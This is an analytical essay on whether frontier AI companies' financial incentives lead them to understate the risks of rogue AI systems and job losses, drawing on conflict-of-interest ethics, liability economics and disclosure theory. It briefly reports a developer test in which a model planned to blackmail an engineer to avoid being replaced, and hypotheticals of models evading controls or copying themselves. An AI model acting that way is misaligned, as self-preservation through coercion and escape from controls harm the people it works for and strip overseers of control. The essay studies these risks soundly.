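# Commercial incentives of AI companies to downplay rogue-system and job-loss risks

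## The claim, and what counts as downplaying a risk

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. They are also the main source of information about what those models can do and how they might go wrong, because much of the testing happens inside the companies before anyone else has access. Critics say that these companies have strong financial reasons to understate the dangers of AI, and that they act on those reasons. The criticism centres on AI systems that act outside human control and on large job losses.

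Geoffrey Hinton has made the claim plainly. He won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and worked at Google for about a decade until 2023. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, interviewer Kate McCann asked him what AI companies know that the public does not. He answered, "Many of the people in big companies I think are downplaying the risks publicly."

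Just before this, Hinton said he believed that many people in those companies understand the risks well. He gave the example of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as someone who understands them and wants to do something about them. Hinton was therefore accusing people of saying less about the risks than they know. The remark is weak evidence, though, because he hedged it with "I think", named nobody as a downplayer and pointed to no document or meeting. It is the opinion of a very well-placed witness, given two years after he left Google.

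Hinton then dismissed as a myth the story journalists like to tell about an honest scientist who had to leave Google to speak the truth. He retired because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and his boss had invited him to stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He still thought it wrong to remain, because nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests: "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship." This can happen without anyone lying or giving an order.

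Hinton also did not say which risks he meant. The conversation had covered AI takeover, autonomous weapons and unemployment, and he next talked about safety research, so he probably meant mainly loss of control. He expects many people to lose their jobs, but he did not specifically accuse the companies of hiding that, so the claim about jobs needs separate evidence.

### Two risks and five channels

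A rogue system is an AI system that pursues actions its developers did not authorise and cannot readily stop. Hinton told Fortune that misuse, in which a person with bad intent directs the machine to make fake videos or carry out cyberattacks, is "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". On the podcast, he described a test in which a model worked out a plan to blackmail an engineer. The testers had let the model read emails revealing that the engineer was having an affair, then told it that the engineer was about to replace it with a better system.

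Job-loss risk is the possibility that AI lowers employment or wages for many workers for longer than they can adjust to. Outsiders can partly track this in public labour statistics, but only the companies can see in detail what their customers use the models for. Outsiders have even less access to evidence about rogue systems, because the most informative evidence often comes from a developer's own tests, which the public cannot look up.

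Companies talk about both risks through several channels, and the penalty for a misleading statement varies widely between them. An executive who gives a rosy forecast in an interview usually faces no penalty. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model on its capabilities, tests and risks, is more detailed, but the developer writes it and chooses much of what goes in. Readers of a research paper may try to repeat the work, but the company still decides which papers to publish. Lobbying is the hardest channel to observe. Hinton's impression was that technology companies tell everyone they favour regulation so long as it does not interfere with innovation, "which basically means we don't like regulation".

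Securities filings are the strictest of these channels. A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, and American law makes the company liable for material falsehoods and omissions in it. This gives its lawyers a reason to list everything that could go wrong. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) found a warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus. Because of the lawyers' incentive, such strong language proves little about how frankly a company speaks elsewhere, but outsiders can compare it with the interviews.

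Companies sometimes discuss these risks bluntly in public. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a message that named economic disruption and the possible loss of control over powerful systems among the dangers of the technology. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The claim that frontier companies never mention these risks is therefore false, at least for Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether the likelihood, severity and detail that a company gives in public match the evidence it holds, and a promise made on listing day doesn't settle that question.

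### The money

OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue and has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The revenue figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. OpenAI's commitments equal fifteen years of revenue at its current annualised rate, and Anthropic's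 equal about eleven. Annualised revenue is partly a projection, however. OpenAI's version combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly extrapolation of recent usage. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg and is cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic took in about $17 billion. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

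### A conflict of interest is a situation

Many of these bills are due however little customers buy. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Some obligations are less firm than others. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had disclosed on 2 November, about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, and the company can leave its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from March 2027. Even so, a company with such commitments badly needs customers to keep buying, and stands to lose from news that frightens them or prompts regulators to act.

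Ethicists call such a position a conflict of interest. The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who wrote it for doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He describes circumstances in which a professional's judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of a study. The secondary interest is usually respectable in itself, like a doctor's living or a company's profit. It becomes a problem when it weighs more than it should in a judgement that other people rely on.

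A committee of the US National Academies later built on Thompson's work. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* states more explicitly that a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence ever occurs. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't imply that she did anything wrong. The committee noted that doctors and researchers sometimes take offence at the term and that some institutions prefer softer phrases such as "relationships with industry". It thought the softer phrases were a mistake, because they hide the risk and the original term isn't an insult.

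The committee looks at a person's circumstances because outsiders can hardly ever find out whether the person was in fact swayed. A professional judgement involves many small decisions, and even a full review of them would probably not reveal the motive behind them. Institutional motives are even harder to discern. People can also be influenced without knowing it, and the social science that the committee reviewed suggests that even small gifts can have an effect. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge a professional by her results instead of her finances, and the experts who can may have to wait until the damage has happened, a problem that applies with some force to rogue systems.

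Other parts of the account are harder to apply to companies. Doctors have a professional oath that establishes which interest comes first, but companies have no equivalent. Their directors owe duties to shareholders, and one could argue that profit is a business's primary interest, in which case it has no conflict. The best reply is that, as the committee remarked, the primary interest depends on the purpose of the activity. Listeners discount what a chief executive says when she pitches a product. But when her company publishes safety results, or tells legislators how likely its models are to escape control, it asks people to rely on it as an expert, so accuracy has to come first. On this reading, Thompson's concept fits system cards and research papers well and advertising badly, with interviews somewhere in between.

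### Three meanings of downplaying

Downplaying a risk means presenting it as smaller than one's own evidence supports, through false statements, selective emphasis or silence. This doesn't depend on the eventual outcome, so a company can downplay a danger that never materializes, and being badly wrong about a danger doesn't by itself mean the company downplayed it. People who accuse a company of downplaying a risk may mean any of three different faults that fit this definition.

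Downplaying a risk sometimes means publicly describing it as smaller than one believes it is. An executive does this if she privately puts the chance of a serious loss of control at one in ten but tells a parliamentary committee that it is negligible. The evidence is any record of her private view, such as emails, board papers, early drafts, testimony under oath or remarks to a different audience. Hinton's accusation is of this kind. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) makes a similar accusation in a historical comparison, where it says that oil companies rejected public concern about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better". A sincere sceptic can look the same from outside, because she also tells the public that the risk is low, but she gives the same figure in the boardroom and plans and spends accordingly.

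Others mean that a person believes the risk is smaller than the evidence suggests. She says in public what she believes in private, so her emails would show no deception. Yampolskiy thinks this is very likely among AI developers. He argues that people whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development find it hard to accept that the product may be unsafe. He also points to more general biases, including optimism bias, the tendency to expect that bad outcomes will happen to somebody else, and motivated reasoning, in which people reject information because it would hurt to accept it.

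He largely treats doubt about AI risk as an error and lists its causes, which will only persuade readers who already think the doubt is an error. Someone with every incentive to be optimistic may still be right. He also says that optimism bias affects most people, so optimism among a company's staff is not by itself evidence that their shares have influenced them. To show that money has distorted a belief, a critic needs an independent estimate of what the evidence supports, and informed people without a stake disagree widely about rogue systems.

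When someone at an AI company changes their mind because of new data, the change can easily be mistaken for commercial bias, especially if the new view suits the company. Someone who revises their view honestly can say which data changed their mind and roughly by how much. They also change their mind just as readily when the data are bad for business, which is the better test but takes longer to observe.

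A company can also be accused of downplaying a risk because of what it leaves out. For example, it might report that its model passed nine safety tests without mentioning that it failed a tenth. Every sentence in the report could be true and sincerely believed, and the report would still mislead readers. Whether this counts as downplaying depends on what the audience has to decide. A regulator deciding whether to permit a release needs to know about the failed test, while a school-leaver choosing a course would like to know which jobs the company expects to automate. Contracts can stop employees from disclosing what a company leaves out, which current and former AI company staff complained about in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Omission is the most contestable form of downplaying because nobody can tell an audience everything, so somebody has to judge what it needs to know.

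Security is sometimes a good reason for silence. The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties clash and either could reasonably come first. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential and also protect the people that patient might infect. A company that discovers how to make its model assist a cyberattack has equal duties to warn the public and to avoid publishing the method. It can often do both by keeping the method secret while disclosing that the weakness exists, how serious it is and whether engineers have fixed it. It can also show the full record to a government body in confidence. If the company hides the problem's existence, or withholds only the results that embarrass it, security does not fully explain its silence.

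### Three invented cases

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has said that there is a 50 per cent chance of heavy job losses within five years. A year later the labour statistics look healthy, and she lowers her figure to 25 per cent. Good news should lower it somewhat. How far depends on how surprising the news would be if heavy losses were really on the way. Perhaps such losses would come late in the period, so that a healthy first year was 60 per cent likely even in the bad scenario, against 90 per cent in the good one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives

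(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4,

a fall to 40 per cent. To justify 25 per cent she must think a healthy first year three times as likely without heavy losses ahead as with them. She may have grounds for that, and she can state them.

The company's internal planning would mostly settle whether she is downplaying the risk. If the internal forecast fell along with the public one, she changed her mind, and economists with no stake in the company can use the same statistics to judge whether she lowered it too far. If the internal forecast stayed at 50 per cent, she is saying less than she believes. It would be a strong hint of this if the sales team still promised customers that they would need half as many clerks, or if her calendar showed that she chose the new figure before the statistics came out.

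Suppose researchers at an AI company find that firms which adopt its product hire fewer young workers, and a year later the study still hasn't been published. The National Academies count failure to publish findings in good time as a breach of professional integrity, separate from bias. But companies also drop studies for ordinary reasons, such as a small sample, a customer's objection to the use of its data, or the lead researcher's departure. A reviewer's doubts about the method carry more weight if they were written down before anyone knew the result. It would also help to know whether another researcher or the communications department stopped the paper.

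Better evidence would come from checking which comparable studies the company published. Suppose it has finished twenty, ten favourable to the product and ten not, and has published nine of the favourable ones and three of the others. If it had picked twelve at random, the chance of getting nine or more favourable ones would be about one in a hundred. The unfavourable studies may still have been worse studies, so an outside referee would have to read them. A register that lists every study before it starts would at least let people count how many went unpublished. If executives spent that year telling interviewers that they had seen no sign of an effect on hiring, while they had the study, the charge would be that they misled people, not just that they left something out.

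The third case is an engineer who owns shares in her employer, sincerely believes that its models are under control, and says so in public. By Thompson's definition she has a conflict of interest, and she would still have one if she were more pessimistic than all her colleagues. Such shareholdings are now common and can be very valuable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the stake of Anthropic's seven co-founders at roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and predicts that the listing will create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees.

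The engineer may not know whether her shares affect her judgement, so asking her will not help. If she has recorded forecasts over the years about which models would fail which tests, anyone can check whether she tends to be too optimistic. Researchers could also show the same test results to engineers with large and small holdings and compare their estimates of the danger. A difference would still be hard to interpret, since optimists are more likely to join an AI company and to keep its shares. A cleaner test would follow the same engineers through an event that changes their stake for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a fixed date on which they become free to sell, provided that they do sell. Even a clear result would describe the group and not establish whether her own judgement was affected. Her optimism might be entirely justified, and no one may ever be able to tell, which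 is why conflict-of-interest rules require a check by someone without shares even when there is no proof about an individual's motives.

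## Why understating the danger of rogue systems can pay

The argument that money pushes AI companies to understate the danger of rogue systems rests on who is harmed when things go wrong and who loses out by speaking up, not on anyone's bad character.

1. If a rogue system did great harm, the company that built it would bear only part of the cost.
2. Candour about the danger costs the company sales, investment or freedom from regulation.
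3. Rivals that keep quiet pick up some of what the candid company loses.
4. So a company that seeks profit will say less about the danger than the public would want.

The conclusion strictly applies only to a company that cares about nothing but profit. Real companies also have other motives, and the strength of the profit motive depends on how much money is at stake.

### The company bears only part of the harm

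An externality is a cost that falls on people other than a company's owners and customers. For example, a factory may save money by not filtering its smoke, while the town pays to treat the asthma the smoke causes. The usual remedy is to make the factory pay for the damage. If courts could make an AI company pay for everything a rogue system destroyed, the company would have a strong financial reason to warn people in time.

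But courts cannot collect more than a company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

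In his model, x is the cost of the care that a company takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)L.

A company with assets y, smaller than L, will instead minimise

x + p(x)y,

assuming that it is indifferent to risk and liable for any accident it causes. Each extra dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves everyone together, so the company stops too early. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. A public warning is a form of care in this sense, since it costs the company something and makes the accident less likely.

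### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion discovers in testing that its model sometimes evades its controls. If the company said so publicly, customers would keep the model away from critical systems and regulators would demand repairs. Together these would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The warning would also knock $20 billion off the company's value. (All of these figures are invented.)

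The warning gains society 0.5 per cent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion. The company can lose no more than the $1.4 trillion it is worth, so it gains at most 0.5 per cent of that, or $7 billion. Because the warning costs the company $20 billion, it is $13 billion better off saying nothing, although the warning is worth far more than that cost to the public.

The judgment-proof problem arises only when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the company could pay for all of it, and the warning would be worth the same $5 billion to the company as to society. The problem therefore can't explain silence about leaked data or faulty products, because a large company can usually pay those damages easily. It also shrinks as companies grow. In the example, a company with more than $4 trillion to lose would issue the warning, because 0.5 per cent of $4 trillion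 is $20 billion.

Compulsory insurance could supply the missing $2.6 trillion. Suppose the law made the company carry that much cover on top of its own assets, and the insurer charged a fair premium based on the risk. A warning would cut the premium by $13 billion. Added to the original $7 billion, that would bring the company to break-even, and with any more cover the company would gain financially by giving the warning. It wouldn't buy such cover by choice, because if it insured the whole $10 trillion, 86 cents of every premium dollar would go towards damage it could never have paid for anyway.

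The insurer must also be able to see how careful the company is. Shavell shows that if it can't, full compulsory cover makes matters worse, because the premium no longer depends on care and the company no longer fears losing its assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise found that insurance requirements tend to improve safety when insurers can observe care. This requirement is a serious weakness for rogue systems, because an insurer can easily see whether a company has issued a warning but may have to rely on the company to learn whether one was needed.

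Lawmakers could also extend liability to a parent company, shareholders or other business partners. If these had more than $2.6 trillion between them and could influence the company, it would be in their joint interest to make it issue the warning. The legal standard also matters. The example has so far assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. If courts counted the warning as due care, a company that had warned would owe nothing, while a silent one would face a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $14 billion. That is still less than the $20 billion cost of the warning, but a company worth just over $2 trillion would now issue it.

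Damage to the company's reputation could make silence the worse bet even without a change in the law. If the test results have a one-in-five chance of leaking, this happens once a leak would cost the company more than $65 billion, about 5 per cent of its value. A loss that large seems quite possible for a company whose customers trust it with sensitive work. But the leak has to come before the disaster, because afterwards the company has no value left to lose.

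Other remedies also have drawbacks. A rule that only companies with $10 trillion may build such systems would shut out a company that could easily pay the expected loss of $100 billion. Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's design, and here the regulator lacks information that the company is withholding. The threat of prison still deters someone whose company has no money left, but Shavell points out that criminal penalties are costly to impose.

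### Would the owners not die too?

One objection is that a rogue system might kill everyone, including the company's owners, so they could hardly dismiss the danger as a risk only to other people.

The objection is strong when the danger is large and the owners believe in it. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the company in the example has a stake of $28 billion, and the warning would cost her $400 million. She might well accept that loss if the warning cut the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point, since the money would be useless to her if humanity died out. A small shareholder would have even more reason to want the warning, because it would cost him about 1.4 per cent of a modest holding.

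If the warning cuts the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000, it saves an average of 80,000 lives out of the roughly eight billion people alive, at a cost to the company of $250,000 each. This is cheap by the standards of public safety in rich countries. But the founder would be giving up $400 million to improve her own chance of survival by one in 100,000. If she thinks only of herself, she will keep quiet, because self-interest gives owners no reason to count the other lives saved.

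The founder may also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway. If she thinks four-fifths of the danger would remain whatever her company did, a warning gives her only a fifth of the safety it otherwise would, while her company loses just as much by giving it. This belief is convenient for someone who wants to carry on and hard to test, but it could be true. Many of the disasters a rogue system might cause, such as the collapse of a country's payment systems, would also leave the owners alive and other people bearing most of the losses.

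### Candour has a price

A company that says its model might slip out of control gives customers a reason to delay buying, investors a reason to doubt its growth and legislators a reason to regulate it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the people best placed to understand the risks of AI products have economic and reputational incentives to underplay them. They were writing about problems such as misinformation and addictive design in products already in use, so their argument applies to rogue systems only by analogy. Their data also give the argument limited support. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical uses or copyright, but the figure for leading universities, which had no comparable products to protect, was just 6 per cent.

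A reputation for safety can also be good for business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that it helps a company attract staff and customers, and that safety research can make a product more useful. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. These benefits give companies a stronger reason to make their systems safe than to tell people the systems are dangerous. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, three studied whether models seek power, and one built a deliberate demonstration of misbehaviour such as deception. The count leaves out unpublished work and is now old. Anthropic has since published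 the blackmail test that Hinton described, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding bad news.

Admitting a specific problem with its own AI probably does a company more commercial harm than warning about AI in general. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning about the dangers of advanced AI and floating the idea of an internationally coordinated slowdown, as Daily Sabah reported, in the same weeks that they announced preliminary filings for stock-market listings. They evidently did not expect these warnings to drive investors away. A general warning applies to every AI company, but if one company admits that its newest model evaded its controls last month, customers can switch to a competitor. The commercial pressure to understate danger should therefore be greatest for disclosures of this kind.

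Political spending gives some idea of what freedom from regulation is worth. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it sees as excessive AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These sums suggest that people with money in AI care a great deal about the rules, but they aren't evidence that anyone concealed a danger. A donor may sincerely think a law is badly drafted. Anthropic's donation also suggests that not every AI company wants to avoid regulation, though David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, says Anthropic wants regulation in order to sideline its competitors.

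### Quiet rivals gain

Much of what a candid company loses goes to its competitors. Suppose that in the worked example every company had to publish the same kind of warning. Customers could not switch to a company that gave no warning, so the cost to each company might fall from $20 billion to $5 billion, which is less than the $7 billion it gains from a lower chance of disaster. Every company would be better off than if none of them published a warning. But each would do even better by staying silent while the others published, so an agreement would hold only if someone could enforce it.

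In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage stating that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

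In a post published that day, Anthropic (2026) said its tests had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It therefore had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also said that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

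The old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Even before the revision, Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely ever to pause. The revision left existing safeguards in place, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

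The episode supports the claim that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, since a company that had built its name on safety cited competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise. But a company that simply wanted to go faster would probably give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Rivals don't always undercut a cautious company, either. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. A framework is easy to copy, though, while a company that pauses could fall behind. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a temporary worldwide suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead.

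Anthropic's promise to pause also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since under the old policy it might then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund report that the company saw this as a perverse incentive that could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. There is no sign that it made the judgement in bad faith, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But this kind of incentive could influence a judgement this close and subjective.

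Dropping the promise may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to be frank. Under the new policy it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and it can say that the risk is too high without having to stop. But, as Williams and Freund note, such a report will attract less attention than a pause, which would show that the company believed its warning enough to make a sacrifice. The company also still largely assesses its own work.

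### Discounting bad news without lying

Executives can understate the danger without calculating that silence pays. Yampolskiy blamed motivated reasoning for much of the optimism among AI developers. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offers a mathematical model of how people with a stake in a project can come to sincerely ignore bad news about it, and of when this motivated reasoning spreads between colleagues.

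In the model, members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. They care about the outcome, but they also feel pleasure or dread when they think about it beforehand. When the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. Denial gives them hope for a while, but it wastes effort and may make things worse.

Whether someone faces bad news or ignores it depends on how his colleagues' optimism affects him. Sometimes their optimism helps him even in bad times, as when a sales team keeps trying through a mild recession. His prospects are then less grim than the news suggests, so he can face it more easily. But if pressing on does damage, colleagues who ignore the warning signs make his future worse. The truth is then more painful to accept, and he is more likely to ignore it too. Denial spreads this way without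 anyone pressuring colleagues or learning from what they do.

Bénabou derives a condition under which the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(H − B) < (1 − α)(−B).

Here q is the probability of good news, H is the project's value after good news, and B is its value after bad news, which is negative if carrying on does harm. The term 1 − α is the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. If good news is 90 per cent likely, H is 10 and B is −10, the left side is 2, and the condition holds whenever more than a fifth of each person's outcome depends on colleagues. Provided that members' feelings about the future matter to them neither too little nor too much, the evidence doesn't determine whether the group ends up in realism or denial. In a hierarchical organisation, staff tend to follow their leaders into one or the other.

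The supporting evidence comes mostly from individuals and from finance. In experiments that Bénabou reviews, people adjusted their beliefs too little when they received bad news about their IQ ranking. Managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. If they had been knowingly selling bad loans, they would hardly have bet their own savings on house prices. Bénabou acknowledged, though, that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief in a whole company.

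He expects collective denial to be most common where a new and complex technology usually makes money but has a small chance of disaster, and where people can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies fit the first condition well but the second less well, because their researchers can often find other jobs, although unsold shares and a professional reputation may tie them to the company's fortunes. We also can't use the model to judge whether a particular group's optimism is mistaken, because it assumes the news was bad.

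Staff with more to lose have more reason to look for danger. If Bénabou is right, they also have more reason not to believe what they find, so heavier liability could have a side effect that Shavell's model leaves out. In Bénabou's model, worse news can push realistic people in closely tied groups into denial. That would be a reason to protect dissenters before any bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone in the group may prefer not to hear them.

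## Why silence does not give a company away

A company gains by hiding a danger only if its silence reassures people. But if everyone knows that companies publish good results and hide bad ones, customers and regulators should assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, so hiding should fail. This is the main theoretical objection to the argument that companies profit from understating danger. Economists developed it in the early 1980s, and it holds under certain conditions.

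### How hiding unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie, but he can leave the label blank or write something vague. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore can't do better than print the true number.

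The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose an AI model's danger is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100 on some scale. The company knows the true number, can prove it at no cost, and wants the public's estimate to be as low as possible.

1. If every company kept quiet, the public would put each of them at the average, 50. A company whose model is at 0 would do better to publish its proof.
2. Once the companies at 0 have published, the silent ones are at 50 or 100, so the public puts them at 75. A company at 50 now does better to publish as well.
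3. Only companies at 100 are left. The public can work this out, so silence no longer hides anything.

Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't depend on competition. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist selling a new product to customers who will never deal with the seller again, and found that even such a seller could not mislead them. An AI company whose newest model has no rival yet is in a similar position. The result also requires no law beyond a ban on lying, so anyone who thinks it describes the AI industry has little reason to support compulsory disclosure.

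Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model in which a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any data the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to show everything.

Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and publicises its top three scores, 95, 90 and 85. A reader who knows there were ten tests can tell that the other seven scores were 85 or lower, but not whether they were 84 or 10. Even a fully sceptical audience can therefore miss a serious failure if it hears only a summary.

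### When the public cannot tell what a company knows

In Grossman's model, the seller discloses the truth "when he knows it", and buyers know that he knows it. Milgrom likewise assumed that the buyer could check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying cases where buyers can't verify how much data the seller has, but left that to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information, and investors cannot tell a manager with nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news.

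Return to the three levels of danger, but suppose that the company has proof only half the time, whatever the danger is. A company without proof can't show that it has none. Companies that can prove 0 or 50 still publish. A company that knows its model is at 100 stays silent, and it now has company. Out of every six companies, on average three have no proof and one is hiding a 100. The three without proof are at 50 on average, so the public's best estimate for a silent company is

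(3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 4 = 62.5.

A company at 50 still prefers to publish, because it would look like a 62.5 if it stayed silent. But the most dangerous company now looks 37.5 points safer than it is. The public reasons correctly, and its estimate is right on average. Companies without proof are worse off, since each looks 12.5 points more dangerous than it would if the public knew it had nothing to hide.

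A company can hide more when the public thinks it is unlikely to have proof. If the public puts that chance at 90 per cent, the estimate for a silent company rises to 87.5 and the worst company gains only 12.5 points. If the public puts it at 10 per cent, the estimate is about 52, and the worst company looks almost average. A company with something to hide therefore benefits if outsiders believe nobody has run the relevant test.

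This applies more to rogue systems than to most product risks. Outsiders know that a car maker runs crash tests, but they may not know that an AI developer has tested whether its model would copy itself to another server. So if the developer publishes nothing on the subject, they can't safely infer that it found a problem.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

The argument so far assumes that the public draws every inference correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people do. In their game, a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average,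 so senders seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected to benefit from it.

The receivers also acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistakes came mainly from those beliefs. Without repeated feedback, many were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information.

In the three-level example, suppose every company has proof and everyone knows it, so hiding would fail if the whole public reasoned correctly. Suppose also that only half of the public does so and rates a silent company at 100, while the other half treats silence as no news and rates it at 50. The average rating is 75, so the worst company looks 25 points better than it is, solely because half of the public is credulous.

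A laboratory game can't show how regulators or large investors behave, since they are paid to be suspicious and can ask questions. But the finding about feedback is a bad sign for the wider public. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out quite soon what the seller left out, whereas people who read a reassuring statement from an AI company may never learn what its staff knew at the time, unless an accident or a leak reveals it. They therefore get few chances to become more sceptical.

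### Proof of safety is expensive and incomplete

Unravelling also requires that disclosure place little burden on the company that publishes. The relevant burdens are those a silent company avoids, such as the expense of a test that outsiders will trust, or the release of details that help rivals or attackers. Losing customers and investors by being candid doesn't count, because a sceptical public would punish silence just as severely. Suppose the burden is equivalent to 30 points of danger for a company whose danger is 50. Publishing would leave it as badly off as if the public rated it at 80. If it stays silent alongside the companies at 100, the public rates them all at 75, so it may well keep quiet, and its silence makes the worst companies look 25 points safer.

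The public must also be able to verify what a company publishes. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The doctor could explain his ulcer research in detail, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. Similarly, an AI company's claim that "our model is safe" is too vague to verify. A full account of its tests may mean little to non-specialists, and specialists can't repeat the tests without access to the model.

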